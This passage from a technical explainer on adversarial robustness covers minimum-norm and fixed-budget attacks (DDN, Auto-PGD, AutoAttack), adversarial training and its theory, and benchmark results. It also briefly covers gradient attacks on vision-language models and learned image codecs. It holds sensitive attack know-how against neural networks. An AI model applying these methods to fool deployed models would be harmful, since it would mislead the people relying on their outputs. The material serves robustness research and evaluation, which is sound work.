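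### Fixing the norm and updating the direction

Rony and colleagues designed a minimum-norm attack without the constant c. Their decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) keeps the changed image at a set distance from the original, the radius, and adjusts that radius as it goes. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, rescale it to length α, and add it to the current change δ.
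2. If the image before this step already fooled the model, shrink the radius by 5%. Otherwise enlarge it by 5%.
3. Rescale δ so that its length equals the new radius.
4. Clip the pixels to the valid range and round them to 256 levels.

The attack returns the closest adversarial example it has seen. The radius starts at 1, and α falls gradually from 1 to 0.01.

On the toy classifier, if we ignore the rounding and start from a radius of 0.2, the radius grows to 0.21, where the label is still class 1, and then to 0.2205, where it is class 2. It then shrinks to 0.2095 and grows to 0.2199. Each shrink and growth together multiply the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the search approaches the boundary slowly. After 15 such pairs, it has found an adversarial example at a distance of 0.2124, compared with a true minimum of just over 0.2121.

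DDN can use cross-entropy because it avoids both problems that led Carlini and Wagner to drop that loss. It rescales the gradient, which removes the huge variation in the gradient's size. The loss has no upper limit, but this does no harm because whether the radius grows or shrinks depends only on the label.

The table gives mean L2 distances for untargeted attacks. Every success rate was at least 99.4%.

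| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, full | 1.40 | 0.154 | 0.469 |
| Carlini and Wagner, 100 iterations, fixed c | 1.59 | 0.173 | 0.986 |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 1.46 | 0.150 | 0.383 |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.42 | 0.148 | 0.362 |

DDN with 100 iterations took about ten minutes for the 1,000 ImageNet images. Its lead in distance there is less certain. Carlini and Wagner had reported an untargeted distance of 0.32 for their own attack on the same type of network, which is smaller than any figure in the ImageNet column. They had also reported 0.91 for DeepFool, while Rony and colleagues measured 0.380. The two groups used different software and different images, and either could explain part of the disagreement.

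The speed also makes minimum-norm attacks usable in training. Rony and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on ordinary images for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), then on DDN examples for 30 more, limiting each change to an L2 norm of 1. Its accuracy was 67.6% under attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 56.1% for Mądry and colleagues' network. But that network was at a disadvantage in an L2 test because it had trained against L∞ attacks.

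### A step size that adjusts itself

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced, leaves the evaluator only the number of iterations to choose. It starts with a step size η of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed region, and halves it when progress stalls. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous movement. For the L∞ norm,

z = Π( x(t) + η · sign(∇x L(x(t), y)) )

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + 0.75 · (z − x(t)) + 0.25 · (x(t) − x(t−1)) ).

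The attack decides whether to halve η at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations these fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early steps have time to explore. It halves η if either condition holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left η unchanged, and the best loss hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step size, Auto-PGD resumes the search from the best point found so far. In the earlier example with the loss δ − δ², steps of 0.2 ended up alternating between 0.4 and 0.6 without raising the loss, so Auto-PGD would halve the step to 0.1. Ignoring the carried-over movement, the next step from 0.4 would land on the maximum at 0.5.

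Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the margin loss. It lost mainly on networks with masked gradients, where a constant step size of 2ε worked best.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Large logits can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as they did with defensive distillation, and they also change the size of the margin loss. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by another difference between logits. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

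DLR(x, y) = −( Zy − max{Zi : i ≠ y} ) / ( Zπ1 − Zπ3 ),

where Zπ1 and Zπ3 are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 with the first class correct, the loss is −0.6/1.0 = −0.6. For logits of 120, 60 and 20 it is −60/100, which is again −0.6. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change it either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the label is right and becomes positive when the label is wrong. It needs at least three classes, so it can't work on the two-class toy model.

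A targeted version replaces the numerator with Zy − Zt, where t is the target class, and the denominator with

Zπ1 − (Zπ3 + Zπ4)/2.

With the old denominator, the loss would be constant at −1 whenever the correct class ranked first and the target third, so its gradient would be zero.

Croce and Hein's averages over the 43 networks show how much the loss and the search each contribute. The PGD row uses the step size that most often did best. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

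| Search | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by four to five points, and replacing the search lowered it by one to two. The DLR loss is only slightly better than the margin loss on average, but on individual networks the margin loss was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

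### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 iterations.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 iterations for each of the nine wrong classes that have the largest logits.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that uses gradients, aimed at nine wrong classes in the same way.
- Square Attack, the gradient-free random search, with 5,000 queries.

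*Less is more* describes AutoAttack as the most used framework for evaluating robustness. AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks from published defences without adapting anything to the individual defence. Accuracy fell below the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 points for 8. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used 180 restarts of PGD. Some of the results, in percent, were:

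| Network | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
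| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The first two rows show the networks of Mądry and colleagues. On their CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack matched the 44.05% accuracy that Gowal and colleagues had reached with 180,000 gradients per image. Zhang and Xu's network had a published accuracy more than 20 points higher than that network's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was lower.

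The other rows show why one attack isn't enough. The cross-entropy attack barely affected Atzmon and colleagues' network because its logits were so large that almost every gradient entry was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work again. FAB had no effect on k-winners-take-all, where the gradient-free Square Attack did best. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while the cross-entropy attack was as much as 89 points behind.

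### What a fixed test misses

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. The k-winners-take-all result supports that caution, because this defence masks its gradients and an attack built for it may bring accuracy below 18.5%. Because the test is fixed, designers can also adjust a defence until all four of its attacks fail, and the resulting score may not hold against a different attack.

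For defences that use randomness, Croce and Hein modified AutoAttack by averaging 20 gradients at each step and leaving out FAB, whose examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make them fail. With this version, they measured lower accuracy than had been published in all nine cases they tried, and the gap was more than 10 percentage points in seven.

### The same attack in different libraries

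Most evaluators download attacks from a software library. *AttackBench* tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, and allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For every image, the benchmark records the smallest distance that any attack found. It then scores each attack by how close its accuracy curve comes to the curve from these best distances:

optimality = (A₀ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A₀ε₀ − area under the best curve).

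A₀ is the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. In the five-image example, A₀ is 0.8, ε₀ is 0.9 and the area under the best curve is 0.40. If an attack returned 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2, the area under its curve up to ε₀ would be 0.48, so its optimality would be 0.24/0.32, or 75%.

In the L2 norm, DDN ranked first on ImageNet and tied for first with Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10, at 92.9%. Versions of Auto-PGD led in the L∞ norm, and one implementation of ordinary PGD made the top five on CIFAR-10. Nearly all the best attacks rescale the gradient, and few use Adam. Those that ranked first all reduce their step size during the run.

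The Carlini and Wagner attack isn't in the top five for any norm, but the benchmark had to cut it to 2,000 passes to fit the limit. Some implementations also compute the gradients of the two logits separately, which uses two backward passes per step when one is enough. The ranking is therefore fair evidence that the attack is inefficient, but poor evidence about what the full version can find.

Scores for a single attack varied widely between libraries. In the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). ART defaults to five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowance before the search could try smaller budgets. Without that limit, the extra starts might have helped. A different default loss had a similarly large effect on ImageNet in the L∞ norm, where Auto-PGD scored 97%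 with the DLR loss in one library and 39.1% with cross-entropy in the original code.

Rankings of attack libraries may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) found the highest average success rate with ART, at 48.5%, compared with 43.8% for Foolbox.

### Current practice and vision-language models

Both original attacks are still used regularly, usually alongside AutoAttack. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) tests a detector against seven attacks, including PGD, the Carlini and Wagner attack and AutoAttack. It gives PGD and AutoAttack a budget of 8/255 but sets none for the Carlini and Wagner attack, so the detection rate for that attack is measured on changes of a different size.

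Budgets can differ even between fixed-budget attacks. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), another paper on detection, follows earlier work and gives FGSM a budget of 0.05 and PGD a budget of 0.02 in its main comparison. It then repeats both attacks at 8/255. It also includes adaptive attacks and uses a gradient-free attack to check for masked gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a framework that automates more of this work, with more than 50 attacks and a built-in test for gradient masking.

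PGD also works on vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in words. The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and choosing each token is a classification. An attacker can therefore add up the cross-entropy over the tokens of the correct answer and use the gradient to change the pixels so that this sum increases.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted PGD on the image inputs of two open-weight models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, and measured how well they answered questions about pictures. Llama 3.2 Vision started with lower accuracy but lost less of it under attack, especially at larger perturbation budgets. Fox and colleagues conclude that a model's ordinary benchmark score doesn't necessarily indicate its robustness. The smaller drop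 is weaker evidence of greater robustness than it appears, because Llama 3.2 Vision had less accuracy to lose and PGD alone can't show whether its gradients were simply harder to follow.

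## How does training against projected gradient descent make a network more robust?

PGD can generate training data as well as test data. In adversarial training, an attack turns every batch of training images into adversarial examples, and the network learns to give them the original labels. Researchers had already done this with FGSM, but Mądry and colleagues used PGD and stated precisely what the training should achieve.

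### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replace each image's loss with the highest loss that any allowed change can cause:

minimise over θ: the average over all (x, y) of max{ L(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

Training against projected gradient descent is a min-max problem, a type that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. The fixed-budget attack is the inner maximisation, which finds the highest loss for each example, and training then minimises the average of these maxima, called the robust loss, in the outer problem.

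A low enough robust loss would guarantee that no change within the budget alters the predicted label. If the cross-entropy stays below log 2, or about 0.69, everywhere in the box around an image, the correct class always has a probability above one half. PGD can't confirm that the loss stays this low, because the local maxima it finds may lie below the true maximum.

The training loop has five steps:

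1. Take a batch of images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
3. Keep the weights fixed and take several PGD steps that raise the loss.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images with the original labels, and use backpropagation to find its slopes with respect to the weights.
5. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, discard the altered images and go on to the next batch.

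The attack has to run again for every batch because the weights keep changing, and an example that fooled the network before an update may not fool it afterward. Mądry and colleagues use only one random start per image in each batch, since each image comes up many times during training and gets a new start each time.

### What the worst case changes in a linear model

A linear classifier shows why this objective produces different weights. Suppose pixel values are measured from mid-grey, so black is −0.5 and white is 0.5. In images of class A, one strong pixel has the value 0.5 and 100 weak pixels have the value 0.05. In images of class B, the same pixels have the values −0.5 and −0.05. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and chooses class A if the sum is positive.

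With every weight equal to 1, an image of class A scores 0.5 + 100 × 0.05 = 5.5. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 can lower each of the 101 pixels by 0.1, which reduces the score to −4.6 and flips the label. If every weight except the strong pixel's is 0, the score starts at 0.5 and the attacker can lower it only to 0.4, so the label stays the same.

In general, the worst-case score for class A is

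w·x − ε · Σi |wi|,

so each weight has to earn more than it costs. A weight of 1 on a weak pixel adds 0.05 to the score but gives the attacker 0.1. Adversarial training therefore pushes that weight towards zero, while ordinary training has no reason to. A deep network has no such simple formula, which is why it needs PGD to find the worst case.

### Is the gradient at the worst input the right one to follow?

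Step 4 treats the altered image as fixed, although different weights would have a different worst image. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, explains why this shortcut can work. It assumes that the loss is differentiable in θ and that its gradient varies continuously with θ and δ. If a single change δ* gives the highest loss, then

∇θ max{ L(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

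For example, suppose the loss is wδ − δ²/2, where w is the only weight and δ ranges from −1 to 1. At w = 0.4, the worst δ is 0.4 and the loss is 0.08. If w rises to 0.5, the loss at the old δ becomes 0.12, while the worst δ is now 0.5 and gives a loss of 0.125. Updating δ adds only 0.005, and this difference quickly becomes negligible as the change in w gets smaller.

Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions because they have kinks where the slope jumps. Most use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and many use max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. Both create kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks make up a set of measure zero, so training should practically never land on one.

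PGD also finds local maxima, but the theorem requires the global maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies within a smaller region where the local maximum is the highest point. The update then lowers the loss on that adversarial example, but it may raise the loss elsewhere in the box.

Ties cause a more serious problem. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and two altered versions of an image have losses a + 2b and a − 2b. At a = 1 and b = 0, both losses are 1. The gradient for the first version is (1, 2), and a step of 0.1 against it gives a = 0.9 and b = −0.2. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3, so the robust loss increases. Lowering a alone to 0.9 would have reduced both losses.

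Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that the gradient at any worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the robust loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Exact ties between worst-case inputs may be rare, but near ties can cause the same problem when the training step is large enough. Near ties are probably common, since Mądry and colleagues' experiments found many separate maxima with almost the same loss.

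PGD training works better than this theory suggests. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. Latorre and colleagues built a training method on the corrected reading of the theorem, and on CIFAR-10 its robustness rose faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling a layer's outputs, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

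Proofs that the whole process converges need strong assumptions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, prove that their version of the method converges, but they assume, among other things, that the loss has a single peak in each box. Mądry and colleagues found many maxima, which contradicts that assumption. Mianjy and Arora (2023) give a guarantee for two-layer networks on linearly separable data, using a modified loss for the attack. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that if the attacker and classifier take turns making their best response, the process may never settle, even when the classifier is linear. *AT-Field* (2026) argues that training samples in different batches can pull the weights in conflicting directions, which makes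 gradient descent cycle.

### The results of 2017

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers and an attack budget of 0.3. With ordinary training, the network correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered test images but only 6.4% of those altered by FGSM. When trained on examples made with 40 PGD steps, it correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered images and 89.3% of images altered by their strongest attack.

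On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they compared three kinds of training on a standard residual network and on a version with layers ten times as wide. The PGD examples came from their seven-step attack:

| Network and training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard width, FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
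| Standard width, PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Training on FGSM examples failed completely against PGD. The wide network was more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, which suggests that it had learned to infer the label from the perturbation. FGSM computes its step from the true label, and it produces such a narrow range of perturbations that a network can memorise their pattern. When the perturbation limit is smaller, the loss is often close to linear within it, so FGSM finds nearly the same points as PGD and training on them is reasonable.

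A network trained against PGD might likewise have adapted to PGD alone. Later tests make this unlikely for changes within the same budget. An early version of the public leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, gives the wide CIFAR-10 network an accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack's four attacks, less than two percentage points below the 2017 figure.

The size of the network also mattered. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters, then kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify ordinary digits, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. A robust classifier has to keep a whole box around each image on the correct side of the boundary, which requires a more complicated boundary than separating only the images. As the networks grew, their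 loss on adversarial examples fell.

The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10. Widening the PGD-trained network raised its accuracy on unaltered images by 7.9 points but its accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1 points, so the extra capacity mostly helped recover ordinary accuracy.

### Does the protection extend to other norms?

Adversarial training protects against the changes it trains on, and a network can meet that goal in ways that don't help against anything else. Mądry and colleagues found an example when they inspected their MNIST network. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time and computes

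ReLU(a·x − b),

which is zero until the pixel's value passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a black pixel raised by the full budget of 0.3 still contributes nothing.

An L2 attack can get past this by making larger changes to fewer pixels. Turning nine black pixels white changes each pixel by 1, and the total change has an L2 length of 3. An L0 attack can also set a pixel to any value, so a threshold can't stop it.

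Mądry and colleagues reported that the network had quite good accuracy under PGD even at an L2 budget of 4.5. Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, got a very different result with the Carlini and Wagner attack, counting only changes with an L2 length of up to 3:

| Iterations allowed | Ordinary MNIST network | PGD-trained MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.2% | 91.7% |
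| 1,000 | 0.05% | 51.5% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 16.0% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 9.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 7.6% |

The slow fall is a sign of gradient masking, and the threshold filters are a likely cause. The gradient is zero for a pixel below its threshold, so the attack has no gradient to follow even when brightening that pixel would help. Qian and Wegman conclude that adversarial examples of this size still exist for the network and are only harder to find. They compared it with their own network, which they designed so that its outputs can't change faster than its input. That network's accuracy levelled off at 20.1% however long the attack ran.

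The thresholds can't fully explain the network's L∞ robustness, though. Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

The protection also doesn't extend to some image changes unrelated to attacks. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images covered in heavy artificial fog, while three L∞-trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, and they say that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption.

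A defender can respond by training on several norms at once, attacking each image under every norm and using all the resulting examples or only the worst. The network's design also affects robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) replaced the first layer of several networks, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolutions. This improved robustness to the L∞ attacks used in training, and improved it even more for L1 and L2 attacks, which were left out of training.

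### Lost accuracy and TRADES

The wide CIFAR-10 network lost 7.9 points of accuracy on unaltered images when it was trained against PGD. The linear example suggests one reason. Suppose the strong pixel has the wrong sign in 5% of images. A classifier that uses all 101 pixels still gets every unaltered image right, because the weak pixels together outweigh the strong one, but it gets every image wrong under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong pixel is 95% accurate with or without the attack. To be robust, the classifier has to give up the useful information in the weak pixels, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered images from 100% to 95%.

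TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), lets the designer choose how much accuracy to exchange for robustness. Its loss has separate terms for the two aims:

cross-entropy(p(x), y) + β · max{ KL(p(x), p(x + δ)) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives for image x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term trains the network to label the unaltered image correctly, and the second, weighted by β, trains it to give the same answer throughout the box.

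For example, suppose a network that chooses between two classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on the original image and 0.5 on the altered one. The cross-entropy on the original is 0.22 and the divergence is 0.19, so with β = 5 the total loss is about 1.19. Plain adversarial training would use only the altered image, for a loss of 0.69. The divergence term in TRADES does not depend on the correct label, so on an image that the network gets wrong, it rewards making the same wrong prediction on the altered image. Only the cross-entropy term pushes the network towards the right answer.

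Croce and colleagues list the TRADES network's accuracy as 84.92% on unaltered images and 53.08% under attack. Its robust accuracy is 9 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, and its ordinary accuracy is about 2 points lower. The change of loss may not account for all of the robustness gain, since later networks trained on plain PGD examples reached similar scores.

### Cheaper training and its sudden collapse

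With seven attack steps, each update needs eight gradient computations instead of one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten-step attack multiplies the computation per training iteration by nine. The factor is nine rather than eleven because an attack step doesn't need the gradients for the weights.

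Wong, Rice and Kolter reduced the attack to one step in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They start from a random point in the box, take a sign step slightly longer than ε, and clip the result. The random start makes the examples more varied than those of plain FGSM. On CIFAR-10, their network reached 43.21% in Croce and colleagues' tables, close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' larger network. On ImageNet, their ResNet-50 reached 26.24%, compared with 29.22% for a ResNet-50 from an earlier library of robust models.

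One-step training can collapse without warning. The network becomes more robust for many epochs, and then its accuracy under PGD drops almost to zero, often within a single epoch, while its accuracy on one-step examples rises. This can happen because training uses only the loss at the end of one long step, which the network can lower by bending its loss surface instead of flattening it. The loss δ − δ² from the earlier example bends this way, and a full step jumps over its peak. Once such a bend appears, training on one-step examples no longer protects the network against the more damaging changes, and the bend gets stronger.

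A simple precaution is to run PGD on a few images during training and stop when accuracy under it falls. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a more direct remedy, a penalty that applies when the gradients at the original image and at a random nearby point have different directions. This keeps the loss close to linear inside the box. A network trained this way reached 43.93% accuracy under attack, though its accuracy on unaltered images was only 79.84%.

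Weak attacks can be useful early in training even when computing time isn't a concern. Wang and colleagues used FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs and PGD for the rest, and the final network was more robust than one trained only on PGD. They suspect that very hard examples interfere with learning basic features. Their full method measures how close each adversarial example is to a local maximum of the loss and requires the examples to be closer as training goes on. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 48.7%, but accuracy under PGD on the margin loss rose only from 46.8% to 47.3%. Part of the gain may therefore be specific to attacks on the cross-entropy loss.

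### Robust overfitting

A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training images but gets worse on new ones. Ordinary training often causes little overfitting in modern networks, even when they fit every training image. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that overfitting is a larger problem in adversarial training. Robust accuracy on test images typically peaks soon after the first reduction in the training step size, then declines for the rest of training, even as robust accuracy on the training images continues to rise.

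The usual explanation is a shortage of data. The network has to fit a whole box around each training image, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Smaller training steps let the network fit the hardest boxes one by one, through detailed adjustments to the boundary that don't help with other images. The simplest remedy is to set some images aside, measure robust accuracy on them during training, and keep the weights that score highest. With this remedy and a fairly wide network, plain PGD training reached 53.42% robust accuracy, slightly more than TRADES.

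Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, connect robust overfitting and other weaknesses of adversarial training to its objective. The attacker in the min-max problem maximises the cross-entropy, but the input with the highest cross-entropy isn't always misclassified, so the network may be training on the wrong examples. They propose giving the attacker and the network different objectives. The objective and a shortage of data could both contribute.

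### The best results so far

More data has been the most effective remedy for the shortage. The table shows some of the steps on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The robust accuracy is the lowest that AutoAttack or any other accepted test has found.

| Main change | Year | Unaltered | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on PGD examples | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
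| Extra unlabelled photographs | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Extra photographs and a larger network | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Synthetic images from better generators | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Still more synthetic images and computation | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row is Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which still ranked first in Croce and colleagues' tables in May 2026. The newest entries date from 2024, so the tables may be missing later results that nobody submitted. The tables also exclude defences that use randomness, run a search while classifying or have mostly zero gradients, all of which are common sources of gradient masking. A second entry from 2024 applies MeanSparse, a modification made after training, to a network of the same design and reaches 73.10%.

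Most of the loss in accuracy on unaltered images has disappeared on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network in the same tables scores 94.78%. Results are worse on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy is 42.66% at the same budget. On ImageNet, the best robust accuracy is 59.68% at a smaller budget of 4/255, with 78.62% accuracy on unaltered images. The ImageNet leader, a large transformer network called Swin-L, is only 0.12 points ahead of another Swin-L trained by a different method.

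Bartoldson and colleagues used the TRADES loss with β = 5 and ten PGD steps. Their synthetic images came from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. They trained the final network on 500 million samples, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. Another network used no real images and still reached 71.7%.

To choose the size of the network and the amount of data, they first trained many smaller combinations and fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic images, one of these formulas is

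loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the one in TRADES). More weights reduce the first term and more data reduces the second, but E remains however large both become. Poorer synthetic images raise both E and the data term.

The formulas suggested that the previous best network was too large for the computation spent on it. A network with 79 million weights, trained longer with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million weights. The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the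 data, since this is about a billion times the computation used for the best network. It applies to this kind of network and training, and a more efficient method could have a different limit.

### How far behind people are the networks?

Bartoldson and colleagues also tested whether people could do better. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the altered versions of those 2,629 images and then the originals, and were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered versions. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 images perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%, compared with 73.71% for the network.

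Using the answers of the three people and of the language model GPT-4, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the altered images no longer deserved their original labels. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people agreed on a wrong class. In the rest, no object was clear. A budget of 8/255 can therefore change what a picture shows, at least on images of 32 by 32 pixels and when the attack targets a robust network.

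Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, which leaves a gap of about 17 points. The true gap could be larger or smaller. Three researchers are a small sample, and the estimate favours people by assuming they would make no mistakes on the other images. The attack also targeted the network, not the people, so their score doesn't measure how well they would withstand changes designed to fool them.

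## What has to change when the target is an image compression model?

A neural codec uses one network to compress an image and another to reconstruct it. An attacker still uses gradients with respect to the pixels and a perturbation budget ε, so much of the method for attacking classifiers carries over. But a codec outputs a compressed file and a reconstructed image, so there is no label to change. It also rounds the first network's output before reconstruction, which blocks the gradient.

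### From pixels to bits and back

The usual design, which Lu, Shi and Ma survey in *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the image x into the latent y, a compact array of numbers.
2. The codec rounds each number to the nearest integer. The result is the rounded latent ŷ.
3. The entropy model gives a probability for every integer that could appear at each position.
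4. An arithmetic coder uses these probabilities to write ŷ as a string of bits. An integer with probability p takes about −log2 p bits, so unlikely integers cost more.
5. At the receiving end, an arithmetic decoder with the same probabilities recovers ŷ exactly.
6. The decoder turns ŷ into the reconstructed image x̂.

The rounding in step 2 acts on the data. It is unrelated to storing a network's weights at lower precision, which is also called quantisation.

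The simplest entropy model, the factorized prior, uses the same probabilities for every image. A hyperprior adapts them to each image. A second, smaller encoder summarises y as another array z, which the codec rounds to ẑ and stores, and a small decoder turns ẑ into probabilities for ŷ. This side information takes bits to store but usually saves more, because a patch of clear sky and a patch of leaves produce very different latents. Many later codecs also predict each latent from the ones already decoded.

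The sender and receiver must compute the same probabilities. Lu and colleagues warn that even a tiny floating-point difference between two devices can make the arithmetic decoder lose synchronization with the bitstream.

Designers train all the networks together on the rate-distortion loss,

L = R + λ·D(x, x̂),

where R is the expected number of bits, usually per pixel (bpp), and D is the distortion, usually the mean squared error. A larger λ gives a better picture and a larger file. Distortion also appears as PSNR, which for pixels between 0 and 1 is −10·log10 of the mean squared error. At 30 dB the error is 0.001, or about 65 on the 0 to 255 scale. Kurihara and Sun (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Attack and Training on Learned Image Compression*, use codecs with λ = 0.0035 at quality level 2 and λ = 0.18 at level 8, so this error adds 0.23 to the loss at level 2 and 11.7 at level 8.

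### A codec small enough to work by hand

Suppose a codec compresses images of two pixels into a single latent, y = 20·(x1 − x2). Its decoder returns (0.5 + ŷ/40, 0.5 − ŷ/40), which is right for images with an average brightness of 0.5. Its entropy model gives the integer k a probability of 2^(−|k|)/3, so k costs log2 3 + |k|, or about 1.58 + |k| bits:

| Latent k | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
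| 0 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| 1 or −1 | 1/6 each | 2.58 |
| 2 or −2 | 1/12 each | 3.58 |
| 5 or −5 | 1/96 each | 6.58 |

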